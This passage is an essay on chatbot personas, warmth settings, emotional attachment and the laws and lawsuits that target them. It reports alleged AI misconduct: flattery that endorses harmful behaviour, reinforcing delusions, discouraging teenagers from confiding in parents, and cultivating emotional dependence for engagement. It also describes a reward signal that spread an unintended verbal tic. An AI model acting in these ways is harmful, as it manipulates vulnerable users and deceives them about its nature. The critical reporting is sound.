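Companies rarely reveal how many people use these controls. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy, a personality since retired, produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses. OpenAI offered seven personalities besides the default at the time. If each had been as popular as Nerdy, the default would still have produced more than 80 per cent of responses. This is only a rough guide, because Friendly may well have been more popular than Nerdy, and the share of responses isn't the same as the share of users. There is no such figure for the warmth control.

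OpenAI published the number while explaining why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. It traced the habit to a reward signal for training the Nerdy personality. The signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which means it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. During training, though, the habit grew at almost the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks it spread partly because some of the model's own answers were used in later training.

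So a personality that few people had chosen changed the default for everybody else. Goblins are harmless, but a reward meant for a warmer setting could presumably affect the default in the same way, making it more affectionate without anyone deciding that it should be. OpenAI hasn't reported this happening, but it began looking for verbal tics because users had complained that GPT‑5.1 was oddly overfamiliar.

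### Does choosing more warmth solve the problem?

The argument for letting people choose is that no single manner could suit a billion users. A programmer who finds encouragement irritating can switch it off, and someone who likes it can have more. After the backlash against GPT‑5, OpenAI must have seen this as a way to end an argument it couldn't win.

A warmth setting helps people who find the default too warm. Whether it helps those most likely to become attached is much less clear, because they may be the ones who ask for more warmth. Participants in the month-long British trial did not choose how relationship-seeking their model was. Lonely people who choose a warm manner might be affected more strongly. Nobody appears to have published a study of who chooses the warmer setting or what happens to them afterwards, though OpenAI could find out from its own records.

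Letting users choose a warmer persona also leaves the company's incentive unchanged. An extra hour of conversation adds the same amount to an engagement metric whether a manager or the user chose the warmth. The company can now say that the user asked for it, which is a fair defence when an adult knows what the setting may do. But the menu offers a friendlier tone without mentioning that users may become attached to the assistant.

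The defence is weaker for teenagers. Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky, writing for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that teenagers can turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm too, even with parental controls on. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, they suggest that this may conflict with OpenAI's commitment not to encourage emotional dependence in teenagers, since a warm voice can affect them even when the model's replies include a statement that it has no feelings.

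### Asking the public

Companies have also consulted the public about the default itself. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, found that they mostly agreed, and changed some passages where they didn't. Microsoft AI's consultation on its draft code is a more conventional example.

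Consultation can correct for a weakness of A/B tests. People may enjoy flattery in their own conversations, as users testing the April 2025 update apparently did, but still say that an assistant shouldn't flatter when asked how it should behave. But neither consultation focused on warmth or attachment, and in both the company decided which suggestions to adopt. Users' complaints have had more effect on ChatGPT's manner, bringing back GPT‑4o within days.

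### Companion chatbot laws

California came close to regulating engagement directly. The July 2025 version of its companion chatbot bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. The clause might have covered Ani's affection score, but lawmakers removed it before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that October.

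California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) broadly defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition plausibly includes ChatGPT and Claude, though the bill exempts many voice-activated speakers and bots used only for work such as customer service. Operators must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured because a company breaks these rules can sue, but the rules don't limit how clingy a company can make a chatbot for adults.

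New York's law, in force since November 2025, resembles California's. It requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders, for both adults and children, that the companion isn't human. One of the features that make a system an "AI companion" under the law is asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. A company that wanted to stay outside the law would therefore have a reason to drop those questions from its assistant's persona, though complying costs so little that few would bother.

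Reminders every three hours also fit poorly with the evidence on attachment, because in the British trial attachment grew through daily conversations far too short to trigger a reminder.

### Adam's Law

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

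Legislators had at least considered regulating the persona itself. The version of the bill from June 25, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), contained several rules on how a chatbot could behave towards a child:

- It could not discourage the child from taking breaks or suggest that the child needed to come back often.
- It could not claim to be human, conscious or sentient.
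- It could not be "excessively sycophantic".
- It could not show product advertisements during a chat.

The June text called a chatbot sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The sycophancy became excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. Telling a learner driver once that the examiner was unfair would almost certainly not count as excessive. The words "or effect" extend the rule to flattery that nobody intended. Prosecutors would still have to show that the flattery raised engagement, and the company holds the A/B tests that could show it.

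The committee supported its concern about engagement by citing a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human answers did. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it. The advertising rule would have reduced the incentive to keep teenagers chatting, since a company earns less from their extra messages if it can't show ads beside them.

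The bill changed again before it passed. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relayed a *Politico* report that amendments made three days before the final vote narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. It is unclear whether OpenAI had anything to do with the amendments. The June wording is therefore a poor guide to what a court will enforce, though it is still good evidence of what legislators wanted to control.

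OpenAI supported the law. In its letter to Newsom, it welcomed the recognition that "AI is not social media" and contrasted the bill with laws on addictive feeds. It had earlier backed a ballot measure with Common Sense Media (2026) that would have banned manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. The two organisations dropped the measure after child safety groups and others objected to its contents and to the use of a ballot. OpenAI's support suggests that the company can accept strict rules on teenagers' personas, though it also had reason to prefer a law it could help to write.

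### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they run companion chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The inquiry is a study and doesn't oblige anyone to change a product. The commission's similar study of social media took almost four years to produce a report.

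China's internet regulator proposed much more direct control in December 2025. Its draft rules on human-like AI would forbid providers to make addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companions could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, which would presumably rule out the character who grabs a departing user by the arm. Users would also get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. These rules would protect adults too. But a company can have a clingy character without having made clinginess a goal, so the ban on design goals has a weakness that California's phrase "purpose or effect" avoids.

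The European Union already bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban is unlikely to cover a persona that makes the average user slightly sadder to say goodbye. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents consent, and for a ban on the most harmful addictive design. The European Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design. Its definitions will determine whether it applies to an assistant's manner as well as to features such as endless scrolling.

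### What the lawsuits allege about the persona

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* that the state accuses OpenAI of building ChatGPT to act as a friend "or even romantic partner" to maximise engagement and subscription revenue. Eight more states sued on October 14. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of posing as a "fake friend". Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents things they had told it.

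Private plaintiffs make more specific claims about GPT‑4o's design. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the death of Alice Carrier, alleges that OpenAI intentionally made the model sycophantic and had it imitate human affectations to keep people engaged. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed the model to become an "irreplaceable confidant" and to promise vulnerable people that it was there with them. In a third case, a user, Chesterton, blames the combination of memory, empathy cues and flattery, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

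These are allegations, and a complaint gives only one side's account. OpenAI's admissions about the April 2025 update support part of that account, but they don't establish why the company made GPT‑4o as it did, or that a different manner would have prevented a particular death. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York subpoenaed internal documents in June on behalf of 42 states. Those documents might establish the company's motive.

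OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Those figures are reasonable evidence against the idea that most teenagers have a chatbot for a best friend, but they provide little information about the minority the lawsuits concern. If 2 per cent of teenage users spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A teenager who uses it for homework can also confide in it the same evening.

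Whether a successful lawsuit would change the persona depends partly on which claim succeeds. The states are suing under consumer protection laws. If a court found only that OpenAI had misled people about ChatGPT's safety, the company might be able to comply by describing the product more accurately. If the court found the design itself unfair or defective, OpenAI would have much more reason to change how ChatGPT talks.

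Companies might argue in their defence that a chatbot's words are speech, or that they merely pass on content. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) argues that the second defence is harder to sustain when a company can shape its bot's voice. OpenAI's warmth control shows that it can. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech and let claims about the app's design proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

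Settlements can still change products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### Has any of this changed ChatGPT?

The best-measured change in ChatGPT's default for adults came soon after a lawsuit. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025, and on October 3 the company released the version of GPT‑5 Instant that did much better than its predecessor in hard conversations about emotional reliance. But OpenAI had started work on emotional dependence before the family sued, and GPT‑4o's flattery had embarrassed the company months earlier. The lawsuit may have sped up the work, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

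The clearest change of persona is the separate default for teenagers that OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, while SB 1119 was before the legislature and after Florida had sued. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that people get this default automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. ChatGPT must not use romantic language with them or encourage emotional dependence, and the ban extends to terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Unlike break reminders, these rules address attachment by changing the persona itself. OpenAI told Global News that it had reviewed the cues a model might give that could lead a teenager to form a relationship with it.

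There is less evidence that it works. OpenAI has begun publishing test results for users under 18, and the subjects it lists include self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content but not emotional dependence. Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and reported in October that some of its protections don't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company can offer teenagers a safe product.
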